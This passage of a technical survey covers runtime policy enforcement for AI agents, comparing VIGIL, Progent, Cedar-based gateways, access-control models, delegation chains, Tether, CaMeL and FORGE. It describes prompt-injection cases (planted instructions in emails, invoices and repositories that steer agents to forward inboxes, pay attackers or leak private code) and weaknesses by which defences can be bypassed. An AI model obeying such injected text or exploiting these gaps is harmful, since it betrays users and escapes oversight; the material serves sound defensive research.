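In the robot test, an agent controlling a robotic arm received ten categories of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without rules, it completed up to 79 per cent of the instructions in a category. With rules, it completed none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. In the driving test, the Apollo driving system with rules obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken the law or got stuck. Eight scenarios is a small sample, and the researchers took the rules from earlier work on the same scenarios.

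The overhead was small. Parsing took 1.42 milliseconds. Checking predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for code, where runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, where runs averaged 9.82 seconds. These figures exclude time spent waiting for a user to respond or for a model to reconsider.

### Rules that refer to earlier steps

Some violations are hard to see in a single action. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes video from a car's dashboard camera. The agent estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to pick out other moving objects. Its written instructions require it to validate the estimate before using it, but in one run it skipped this step. Each tool call was permissible on its own, and the final output passed its format check.

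VIGIL checks such rules against the trace. It first converts the agent's tool calls into a uniform list of events, each with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. A language model translates the written instructions into VIGIL's policy language, using only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. Li and colleagues call this grounding. For the camera example, the grounded rule requires that for every event $e$ that uses an estimate,

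$$\bigvee_{e' \prec e}\big(\mathrm{validates}(e') \wedge e'[\text{target}] = e[\text{transform}]\big).$$

In words, some earlier event $e'$ must have validated the same value that $e$ uses. An SMT solver checks this condition against the recorded facts. If they conflict, it identifies the event responsible, and VIGIL can block that event before it takes effect.

Six basic forms cover most rules, including "never A", "A only after B" and "after A, eventually B". VIGIL can decide the first two while the agent runs. It decides an open-ended duty, such as the third, only when the run ends, which fits the limits on enforcement that Schneider and Ray describe. A user of the payments assistant could write "pay only after confirming" and link the two events by invoice number. One confirmation would then cover any number of payments with that number, because the form requires only that an earlier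 confirmation exists. The language also has no addition, so the payment cap would still need a total calculated outside it.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent, which restricts each tool call to a list of permitted ones, and with a language model that judges the whole trace. They assembled 152 recorded runs whose documentation contained enforceable rules, and 72 of these runs broke a rule. They also reused runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and SafeAgentBench, where a single action is usually enough to identify the violation. The table gives F1 scores for the two public benchmarks. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of violations caught.

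| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) | AgentDojo, F1 | SafeAgentBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 94.2% | 96.3% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 91.9% | 96.0% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 89.9% | not run |
| Model as judge | 48 | 5 | 94.1% | 86.9% |

VIGIL's large advantage appears only on the set that Li and colleagues assembled to include violations across several steps. Part of the gap with AgentSpec may also come from how they used it. They say AgentSpec cannot reach evidence elsewhere in the trace, but Wang and colleagues define its predicates as functions of the run so far, so a programmer could write one that searches for an earlier validation. The comparison does show how AgentSpec performs when nobody writes that function by hand. VIGIL also depends heavily on matching values across events. When Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts arguments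 from commands and scripts, the share of violations caught fell from 95.8 to 63.9 per cent.

VIGIL's reliance on the trace can also make it miss violations. In one case, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and then deleted the original file without the required integrity check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so neither appeared as an event in the trace. If a rule and the trace use different names for the same action, the rule's condition matches nothing and the rule may never take effect.

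### Translating rules from prose

Many rules begin as prose in a company handbook, a tool's documentation or a user's request, and are then translated into a policy language. Mistakes can come from enforcement or from translation. In an enforcement error, the gate fails to apply the rule as written, for example because an action never reached it. In a translation error, the gate correctly applies a rule that differs from what the person meant. Making the gate more reliable does not fix a translation error, because the rule itself has to be corrected.

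Wang and colleagues' driving experiment comes close to isolating the effect of translating laws into rules, because the enforcement mechanism stayed the same. Hand-written rules produced lawful driving in all eight scenarios, while rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from the laws did so in five. In two of the failures, the model hadn't specified the right behaviour at traffic lights. In the third, it applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. Some of the successful rules were crude, such as one that made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres.

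For code, o1 was given a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and the rules it wrote caught 87.26 per cent of the rest. Many failures came from rules that followed the examples too closely. A rule meant to protect critical configuration files, for instance, might list only the files in the examples. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report 95.56 per cent, which they describe both as precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and as the share of risky cases stopped. They also report a recall of 70.96 per cent. Recall is by definition the share of risky cases stopped, so the generated rules may have missed either about 4 per cent of hazards or about 29 per cent. One rule missed a kettle full of wine on a stove. Another, translated from a vague instruction not to pour liquids with unsafe results, banned all pouring and would have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

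VIGIL's false alarms have similar causes. It raised them in 8 of 80 harmless runs (10 per cent), and Li and colleagues trace such errors to translation. In one case, the documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. All of these percentages measure how the complete system behaved on a set of test cases. They don't compare the generated rules directly with the intended ones, so they miss any mistranslation that doesn't affect a test case.

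Li and colleagues also studied skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. In 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 as real violations. Some came from gaps in the written instructions, which a translator could not have filled. One NVIDIA workflow for submitting jobs to a computing cluster set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting expensive jobs. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

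A system can also generate rules for a single request. If the user asks the assistant to pay one supplier's March invoice, a generator could permit one transfer of that amount to that supplier and nothing else, which is much tighter than a standing cap of $1,000. Li and colleagues place Conseca among the systems that generate or compile policies for a particular task. But if the generator reads the invoice to find the amount, an attacker who can alter the invoice can also influence the rule. VIGIL's translator raises a related concern because it uses vocabulary from the run, which may include outside text.

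Automated checks can catch some translation errors. AgentCore drafts Cedar policies from plain English, and AWS's documentation describes checks that compare each draft with the tool's schema and look for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These would catch a misspelt parameter, but they may well accept a rule that covers all calendar changes instead of only bulk ones, because that rule is well formed and sometimes applies. Finding such an error requires knowing what the policy's author wanted. One way to find out is to translate the prose twice and use a solver to look for a request that one draft allows and the other forbids. The author can then answer a concrete question, such as whether the assistant may move a single appointment. This comparison misses any mistake that both drafts share.

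### Policy languages in current products

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the release of AgentCore's policy feature in March. Administrators attach Cedar policies to a gateway between agents and tools, and the gateway evaluates each request before allowing or denying it. AWS also documents a mode in which the gateway logs its decisions without enforcing them, so a team can find mistranslated rules before they block anyone's work. Ray's two agents show why the team can't predict from these logs how an agent will respond to refusals. A later post, HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes drafting AgentCore policies in another language, Dogwood, from imported policy documents.

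Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or YAML, a plain text format that suits simple lists of permissions. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, the toolkit denies a request whenever evaluating the rules produces an error, the opposite of Cedar's default. It runs as a software layer around the agent and does not control the operating system, and the project recommends putting agents in separate containers for stronger isolation. The toolkit was still in public preview in 2026.

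The summary also cites benchmarks in which no policy violation got past the toolkit. Those benchmarks measure only whether the rules are enforced as written, so a gate could get the same result while enforcing a payment cap that someone had mistyped as $10,000.

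## Deciding whose authority an agent may use

The Cedar policy for the payment cap named a single principal, the assistant. But the assistant has no money or suppliers of its own. It pays with a user's authority, runs on software that a company configured, and may hand part of the job to another agent. If the gate checks the wrong principal, it will let through payments it should block, even if the rule is correct.

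### Four ways to decide on one payment

Consider the $400 payment again, proposed on a day when the supplier has already received $700. Access-control systems mostly use one of four models, or a mixture of them, to decide whether to allow such a request.

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and roles to principals. An administrator might create a "payments assistant" role, let it use the transfer tool and assign it to the agent. The agent could then make a $400 payment or a $40,000 one, because the role permits use of the tool without limiting the amount.

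Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request based on facts about the principal, the action, the resource and the circumstances. If those facts include the amount and the day's total, it refuses the $400 payment. The payment cap in Cedar works this way, so its running total had to come from a ledger. Surapani and colleagues warn that without such a source, an attribute-based decision may rest on facts that the agent itself produced.

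Relationship-based access control grants permissions based on links between people and things. It might allow the payment if the assistant acts for a user who manages the project that ordered the goods. When the project gets a new manager, the permission passes to them without anyone editing a role. This rule also allows the $400, since the relationship doesn't depend on the amount.

Capability-based access control uses unforgeable references that both name a resource and permit the holder to use it. If the user gives the assistant a capability to pay this supplier up to $300 before midnight, the $400 payment fails because the assistant has no capability that covers it. However, a capability for the payments service would be about as broad as the role.

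Surapani and colleagues recommend combining the models: roles for broad entitlements, attributes for the details of a call, relationships for who may act for whom, and capabilities for authority that one agent passes to another.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something that person isn't allowed to do. In the textbook case, a compiler had permission to write to its own billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and no way to tell which one applied to this file. Capabilities prevent this because the user would have to give the compiler a reference to the billing file, which the user doesn't have.

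Surapani and colleagues describe how an agent can repeat the mistake. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user only asked for a summary. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service executes the transfer. The service can verify which program is calling, but it has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

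An agent is more exposed than the compiler was because its actions come from a language model that processes the user's request and the stranger's text in the same context.

The remedy is to check each call against what the user delegated. In another of the review's examples, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The user delegated only the authority to read one week of one calendar, so a gate that enforces this limit can refuse both the salary lookup and the email without having to detect that the invitation is an attack.

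The information available to the gate depends on where it is placed. At the email service, it can check the token and the recipient but not the task, so it must either refuse all outside email or allow this one. Next to the agent, it can check the task, but a sub-agent that calls the email service directly will bypass it. The review therefore recommends checks in both places.

### A chain of principals

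To keep track of whose authority is in play, Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers:

- The human user, whose request or consent starts the work.
- The operator, the organisation that configures the agent, chooses its tools and sets its policies.
- The orchestrator, the main agent, which plans the task and decides what to call.
- Sub-agents, to which the orchestrator hands parts of the task.
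- Tool endpoints, such as a bank's payment service or a mailbox.

Users and operators limit each other. A user may ask for something that the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. If $S$ stands for the set of actions that each principal may authorise or perform, a sound chain satisfies

$$S_{\text{sub-agent}} \subseteq S_{\text{orchestrator}} \subseteq S_{\text{user}} \cap S_{\text{operator}}.$$

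The tool endpoint should accept a call only if the call is in the first of these sets, but in practice the endpoint often receives only the last credential in the chain. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

### Passing on authority that can only shrink

Attenuation means that each principal passes on no more authority than it received. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The permission covers one flight to Tokyo on that date for up to $1,500. The orchestrator delegates the booking to a sub-agent, which finds a flight for $847 and calls a payment tool.

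| Step | Authority passed on |
|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | Book a flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, for at most $1,500 |
| Orchestrator to sub-agent | The same, or less |
| After the search | Could shrink to one payment of $847 to one airline |

The sub-agent can't raise the limit or switch to Osaka, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. If instructions on a page lead it to try to buy a $1,450 ticket, as in the last row, the payment is within the original limit and only the narrower permission stops it. But an attacker who controls the page may influence the amount that permission allows, as with a rule generated from an invoice.

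Shrinking each permission doesn't limit what the permissions allow in total. If the orchestrator gives two sub-agents a $1,500 limit each, both permissions satisfy the rule, yet together the sub-agents can spend $3,000. The payment tool has to count both sub-agents' spending in one record.

Some tokens make attenuation hard to undo. The holder of a macaroon can add restrictions to it, such as a recipient, a deadline or a limit on uses, but can't remove any. Biscuit tokens work similarly and carry rules in a small logic language. Either would suit the flight booking if the payment service could interpret the restrictions. A shared format doesn't ensure that, because one company's rules may have no equivalent of another's "flight booking".

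### What current tokens carry

Most delegated access on the web uses OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind the screens where users give an application permission to read their files. An authorization server issues the application a token with an expiry time and a list of scopes, such as `email.send`. That scope doesn't specify the intended recipient, what the message may contain or which task it serves. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can carry structured details of a transaction, and the token exchange extension lets a service obtain a token to act on someone's behalf. Neither provides a common vocabulary for tasks or a way to translate a user's request into that vocabulary.

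The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call tools, builds its authorization on OAuth. MCP's July 2026 revision requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token. It also includes a step-up procedure, in which an agent starts with narrow scopes and requests more when a server rejects a call because those scopes are insufficient. According to Surapani and colleagues, these rules cover only the hop from client to tool server. They don't carry the user's task, record the chain of principals or narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another.

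The review sets out seven requirements for authorising agents. Two of its four authors used published specifications and documentation to rate how far several configurations meet them. The table applies the requirements to the flight booking and gives the ratings for a tool server that uses MCP and for Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for running agents.

| Requirement | In the flight booking | MCP | Bedrock Agents |
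|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The payment service can verify the chain back to the user | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | The sub-agent's permission names this booking | Substantial | Partial |
| Attenuation | No agent can raise the limit or change the destination | None | None |
| Aggregation bounds | Combined use of information stays within the task | None | None |
| Temporal validity | Cancelling the task ends the permission to pay | Substantial | Substantial |
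| Runtime enforcement | A gate checks the charge before it happens | Substantial | Substantial |
| Tamper-resistant audit | The user can trace the charge to the request afterwards | Partial | Substantial |

The ratings are generous because they measure coverage within the scope each mechanism sets for itself. Bedrock Agents gets "substantial" for attributability because every call traces to a service role, although the record doesn't identify the human user. Both systems get "substantial" for temporal validity because their credentials expire, but neither ends a permission when the task ends. In the same ratings, a hypothetical workflow between two organisations that share no identity provider or logs met none of the seven.

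Stronger signatures would help with attributability, and some early proposals have every agent in the chain sign its own step. But a signature only proves that the holder of a key delegated some authority, which doesn't establish that the user wanted this particular flight.

### Least privilege at five levels

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which to apply it to an agent. If the user asks the payments assistant to list this month's unpaid invoices, they look like this:

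- Tool: the assistant sees the invoice search and not the transfer tool.
- Invocation: the gate asks whether the current step needs the search at all.
- Argument: the search covers this month's invoices only.
- Returned data: the result contains amounts and due dates, with bank details removed.
- Delegation: a sub-agent that reads the invoices can't send email, even if the assistant can.

Developers often give agents far more authority than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a classic access token. The token's `repo` scope gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository. An attacker reportedly exploited such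 excess authority by planting an instruction in a public repository that led an agent to publish its user's private code.

A token restricted to reading that one repository would have stopped the attack. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository. A fixed set of permissions that covers every task will allow more than most tasks need.

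The alternative is to set permissions for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user tells to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The system could erase the agent's context and derive new permissions, which is secure but loses everything the agent has learned. Otherwise, it has to change the permissions while the context contains text that outsiders wrote.

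### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, take the second course. Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules, and a language model writes and revises the rules as the task proceeds. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, subject to conditions on the arguments. A policy for paying one invoice might contain these two:

```
allow transfer when { to == "supplier-17" and amount <= 300 }
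forbid transfer when { to in ["acct-31", "acct-44"] },
    fallback request user inspection
```

In Progent, as in Cedar, a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `allow` rule, and a call that matches no rule is refused. When a `forbid` rule matches, Progent carries out that rule's fallback, which can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message and let the agent continue. Conditions can compare values, search lists and match text patterns, but they refer only to the arguments of the current call and can't add numbers. A separate component must therefore enforce the daily payment cap.

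Before the agent starts, the language model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes the first policy. No outsider's text is present at this stage. After a tool call, the model decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the result. If it may, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

An SMT solver compares the new policy $P'$ with the old one $P$. Writing $A(P)$ for the set of calls that a policy allows, the solver checks whether

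$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If an updated policy allows only calls that the old policy already allowed, the update is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes nine permissions and adds one. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the policy.

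Progent's running example shows both kinds of update. A user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes expanding the policy with three more tools. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. When the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks it because no rule allows sending email, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

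The guarantee limits the size of the permitted set but doesn't ensure that its contents are right. Suppose the first policy allows a $300 payment to any recipient, because the account number is in an invoice that the agent hasn't read yet. An attacker who has altered the invoice can get the model to restrict the policy to payments to the attacker's account. Progent applies this change without anyone's approval because it narrows the policy.

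Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks, using gpt-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, which has ten scenarios. The researchers report that the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. On AgentDojo, a simpler defence that removed whole tools and ignored their arguments let more attacks through, and the agent completed fewer tasks.

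These results barely test monotonic confinement. The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the low attack rates reflect how well gpt-4o wrote the policies. The first policy alone, without updates, brought the AgentDojo attack rate down to 2.5 per cent. Allowing updates improved both security and task completion. Refusing all expansions blocked more attacks than approving them all, and human review of the first policy and every expansion brought the rate to zero. For the human review, the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would, for instance, never allow payments to unrestricted recipients.

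Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would face few requests. But a reviewer who approved them out of habit would provide little protection. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

The tests also leave out attacks that stay within the task's permissions. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, reasoning that Progent isn't meant to stop them. On ASB, most remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones, and the researchers' handwritten rules stopped these attacks too. Progent also doesn't always achieve complete mediation. It can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent's code, but it then misses any tool built into the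 agent.

### Making authority temporary and costly

Parkinson and colleagues instead propose an agent that starts with a small set of permissions and borrows more for limited periods. Each borrowed permission uses up part of a budget while the agent holds it. The budget refills over time, and the agent's planner can see how much of it each permission uses. Sub-agents draw on the same budget as their parent, so delegating doesn't increase it.

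The price rises with the power of a permission and with the danger of what the agent has already handled. The base rate is 1 unit a minute for reading and 3 for writing. The issuer of permissions multiplies these rates by $1/(1-\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session has reached. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. Once the agent has read public issues, which are untrusted input, the session has one of the three, so $\phi = 1/3$ and the multiplier is 1.5. Permission to read the code of a public repository costs 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access opens an outside channel, which raises $\phi$ to $2/3$ and the multiplier to 3, so the two permissions together cost $(1+3)\times 3 = 12$ units a minute. In a simulated repair of a build, the agent reads for six minutes, requests write access, and gives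 up both permissions six minutes later. It spends 93 units, including a small surcharge for repeated requests. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes would cost 240 units.

The issuer refuses to grant the third element of the combination, whatever the agent's budget. In a simulated attack, an injected instruction makes the agent gain access to eight private repositories and then try to publish their contents. The issuer refuses permission to publish, even after the read permissions have lapsed, because the code may still be in the agent's context. The budget alone would have been a weak defence, since publishing private code takes seconds. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and haven't tested whether planners respond to the prices.

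### Subgoals that the agent sets itself

On a long task, an agent sets intermediate goals, revises them and hands some to other agents. Permission for the original task may cover every call the agent makes, even though the plan as a whole has become something the user never approved.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, illustrate this with an agent that investigates a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review and route customer traffic to the selected version. The task forbids sending customers to a version that nobody has reviewed. Compare two runs:

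- Select the unreviewed version, record a review, route traffic.
- Select the unreviewed version, route traffic.

The first run is acceptable and the second isn't, but both end with the same call. A gate that checks only the current call against a fixed list of permissions must either allow that call in both runs or block it in both. Progent's solver wouldn't catch the problem either. If the policy allowed all three calls from the start, it can stay unchanged throughout the second run, so the solver has no expansion to report.

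Zhu and Wang require the agent to get each new subgoal authorised before acting on it. The user, or a trusted service, first approves a structured description of the task that includes the set $L$ of permitted sequences of actions. After the agent has carried out a sequence $t$, the remaining options are the sequences that can follow $t$ without leaving $L$, written $t^{-1}L$. If $K_{\text{parent}}$ contains the continuations that the current goal allows, a new subgoal with possible continuations $K_{\text{new}}$ must satisfy

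$$K_{\text{new}} \subseteq K_{\text{parent}} \cap t^{-1}L.$$

Once the agent has selected the unreviewed version, $t^{-1}L$ contains "record a review, route traffic" but not "route traffic" alone. If the agent proposes a subgoal that skips the review, the checker rejects it before any traffic moves. A subgoal also can't exceed its parent's resources or drop an unfinished duty. If the policy or a relevant fact changes, earlier approvals lapse and the agent must apply again. A second check runs just before each action, so approval of a plan doesn't extend to a call that departs from it. None of these checks relies on the agent's own explanation of a subgoal.

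In a test on 96 cases, the mechanism prevented every forbidden outcome in the 48 runs that drifted and let all 48 matching harmless runs finish. A simpler checker with access to the permitted sequences and the full history missed 11 of the drifted cases. These violations involved resources, outdated approvals or the combined results of several subgoals. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Zhu and Wang wrote out each task's actions, states and rules in a finite model that the checker could search completely. Their method assumes that such a model already exists for the real task, and it covers only one user and one task at a time.

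### Permitted calls with an unauthorized result

Calls that are each permitted can together produce a result that nobody authorised. The payment cap deals with this by keeping a total, which works because the rule's author knew which quantity to add up. With information, it is often unclear what to count. Suppose the assistant may ask a personnel database for total salaries, provided that each total covers at least five people. It asks for the total for a six-person team and gets $480,000. It then asks for the total for the team's members in the London office, which is everyone except Dana, and gets $395,000. Both queries obey the rule, but subtracting the second answer from the first gives Dana's salary, $85,000. Limiting the number of queries would prevent this only if the limit were one.

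Database researchers have studied such attacks for decades and can defend against some of them by checking combinations of queries or adding noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues doubt that these methods carry over to agents, which combine calendars, locations, emails and contacts by reasoning in ordinary language. Three calendar entries and a hotel receipt can together disclose a planned merger, and no arithmetic reveals this in advance. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps. Of the ten families of mechanisms they examined, eight offered no coverage. Information-flow control and records of where data came from offered partial coverage, but neither could limit the combined use of information to what the user's task required.

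Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one agent reads outside email and writes summaries to a shared folder, and another reads the folder and can approve payments. Neither permission set looks alarming by itself, but together they create a path by which a stranger's email could influence payments. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes finding such paths before the agents run. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. It then counts the permissions of every agent reachable by following the arrows.

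To keep the map manageable, the method drops arrows that score below a threshold the company chooses. The score depends on how far apart the agents' resources lie in the company's hierarchy. Two resources that share only the company itself score 0.5, and two that share a department one level down score 0.125. The method then multiplies the score by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. With a factor of 2, the scores become 1 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.4 would keep the first arrow and drop the second. A high threshold may remove a short but dangerous path within the finance department. Parisel's argument is theoretical, and an arrow in his map means only that one agent could influence another. Finding out whether a stranger's text actually reached a payment requires following the data through the run.

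## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Suppose a company lets a coding agent read its sensitive server inventory to run local checks, and also lets it upload a status report to GitHub. Neither permission determines whether the agent may upload the report after copying the inventory into it. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, point out that a Cedar policy permitting uploads of the report would permit this one too, because the file's name and destination haven't changed. An application could include the origin of the report's contents in each request, as it could the running total for the payment cap, but some component has to work out that origin.

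Information-flow control tracks data by labeling it, updating the labels as the data moves, and checking them before an action uses the data.

### Labels and how they combine

Sistla and colleagues use four confidentiality labels (Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret) to limit where data may go, and two integrity labels (Trusted and Untrusted) to limit what it may influence. The payments assistant needs both kinds to keep customer records from reaching strangers and to prevent a stranger's email from determining who gets paid.

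The notation $\ell_1 \sqsubseteq \ell_2$ means that $\ell_2$ is at least as restrictive as $\ell_1$. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join, $\ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2$, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If each label is a pair of confidentiality and integrity, the join works on each part separately:

$$(\text{Sensitive}, \text{Trusted}) \sqcup (\text{Public}, \text{Untrusted}) = (\text{Sensitive}, \text{Untrusted}).$$

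A summary of the inventory and a stranger's email is therefore both sensitive and untrusted. Neither the inventory's label nor the email's is more restrictive than the other, so the pairs don't form a single scale. They form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join and the reverse, a meet.

Schneider's analysis implies that a gate can't enforce an exact rule about information flow. With labels, a gate can instead enforce a stricter rule that it can check on a single run, by refusing to send anything that *may* derive from sensitive data.

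Tracking data in this way is another way to enforce the assistant's personal-data rule. The company could label its customer database Sensitive and block emails to unapproved recipients if they contain anything derived from it. The gate would then not need a judge to read each message. But it would also block an email that mentions only the number of customers, and it would miss personal data from a source nobody had labelled.

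### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Tether, a system from Google DeepMind and co-authors, applies such labels to an agent that runs shell commands. In its main example, the inventory starts as Sensitive and all other files as Public. One rule allows uploads of Public files only.

| Step | Tether's decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | | Public |
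| Upload the report to GitHub | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report to GitHub | Refuse | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, each copy keeps the label, so the same rule applies however many copies the agent makes.

A rule that searches a log of past events has to describe the chain of copies the data went through. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, which adds conditions about past events to Cedar. With $m$ kinds of copying operation, covering every chain of up to $k$ copies takes $\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$ patterns, or 120 for three kinds of operation and up to four copies. A single rule could instead block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a report copied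 from a public template.

Tether can lower a file's label. If the agent copies a public template over the report, the report no longer contains the inventory, so Tether resets its label to Public. Tether also raises the label on the model's context whenever a command's output reaches the model, but it never lowers that label.

The `cp` command doesn't change the context's label, because the model never receives the copied text. But if the agent runs a script that reads the inventory and prints only "all servers healthy", the context becomes Sensitive. A fuller version of the upload rule checks the context as well as the file, so after this script the agent can't upload even a public report to GitHub. A user who wants both local checks and uploads would have to do the uploads first or use separate sessions.

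### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) aims to stop untrusted text from changing what the agent does. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design and extend it. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program. For a user who wants to message Bob, whose address is somewhere in a chat channel, the program might be:

```
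messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

A quarantined model without tools reads the chat messages and returns an address, which an interpreter stores in the variable `email`. The planning model never reads the messages, so text planted in the channel can change the address but can't add a line to the program. To protect the address, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. A policy function checks these tags before each tool call.

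The tags are conservative, so an address that the quarantined model extracted from untrusted text remains untrusted even if it is correct. An example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data. This rule would stop an attacker who altered an invoice, whereas the policies that Progent generates may not. It would also stop the assistant from paying a genuine invoice if the amount was read from that invoice. The company would need a trusted source for both the recipient and the amount, such as its own supplier list and purchase orders.

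Untrusted data can still influence which of the planned steps run, because it can select among branches already in the program (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). If the plan is to pay $400 once the supplier's email confirms delivery, the supplier decides whether the payment happens, although the user chose the recipient and the amount. CaMeL is also poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever Alice's email says", because the plan depends on the email, which the planning model can't read.

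CaMeL has to trust the user's request, the system prompt, the output of some tools, the interpreter and the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult because the interpreter uses a restricted form of Python, with dynamic types and exceptions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a small formal language that can model CaMeL. In that language, changing untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted. Applying the theorem to a working system would require showing that its interpreter behaves like the model. Christodorescu and colleagues add that CaMeL's design assumes tools with clear meanings, which browser agents lack.

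### When agents pass data to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent calls another. The calling agent may place an untrusted value inside the instructions it sends. The receiving agent treats those instructions as its user's request, so its planning model reads the value as trusted text. The value loses its untrusted mark even though each agent has followed its own rules. Under a mild assumption about what users can request, the researchers show that protecting each agent individually cannot rule out this failure in any hierarchy of two or more agents if any tool returns untrusted data.

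Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. On their multi-agent extension of the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of runs without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with each agent protected individually, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer legitimate tasks under multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. They ran CaMeL without any policies on its tags, so the attack rates measure only how well the plan was protected.

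### FORGE: querying a record of dependencies

FORGE, a monitor described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), can be added to an existing agent or group of agents, whereas CaMeL requires a particular kind of agent. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later one that may depend on it. Before an action takes effect, the monitor follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have influenced it, including events in other agents.

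Policies are in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. A Datalog rule can refer to itself, so a short policy can follow data over any number of steps. In simplified form:

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

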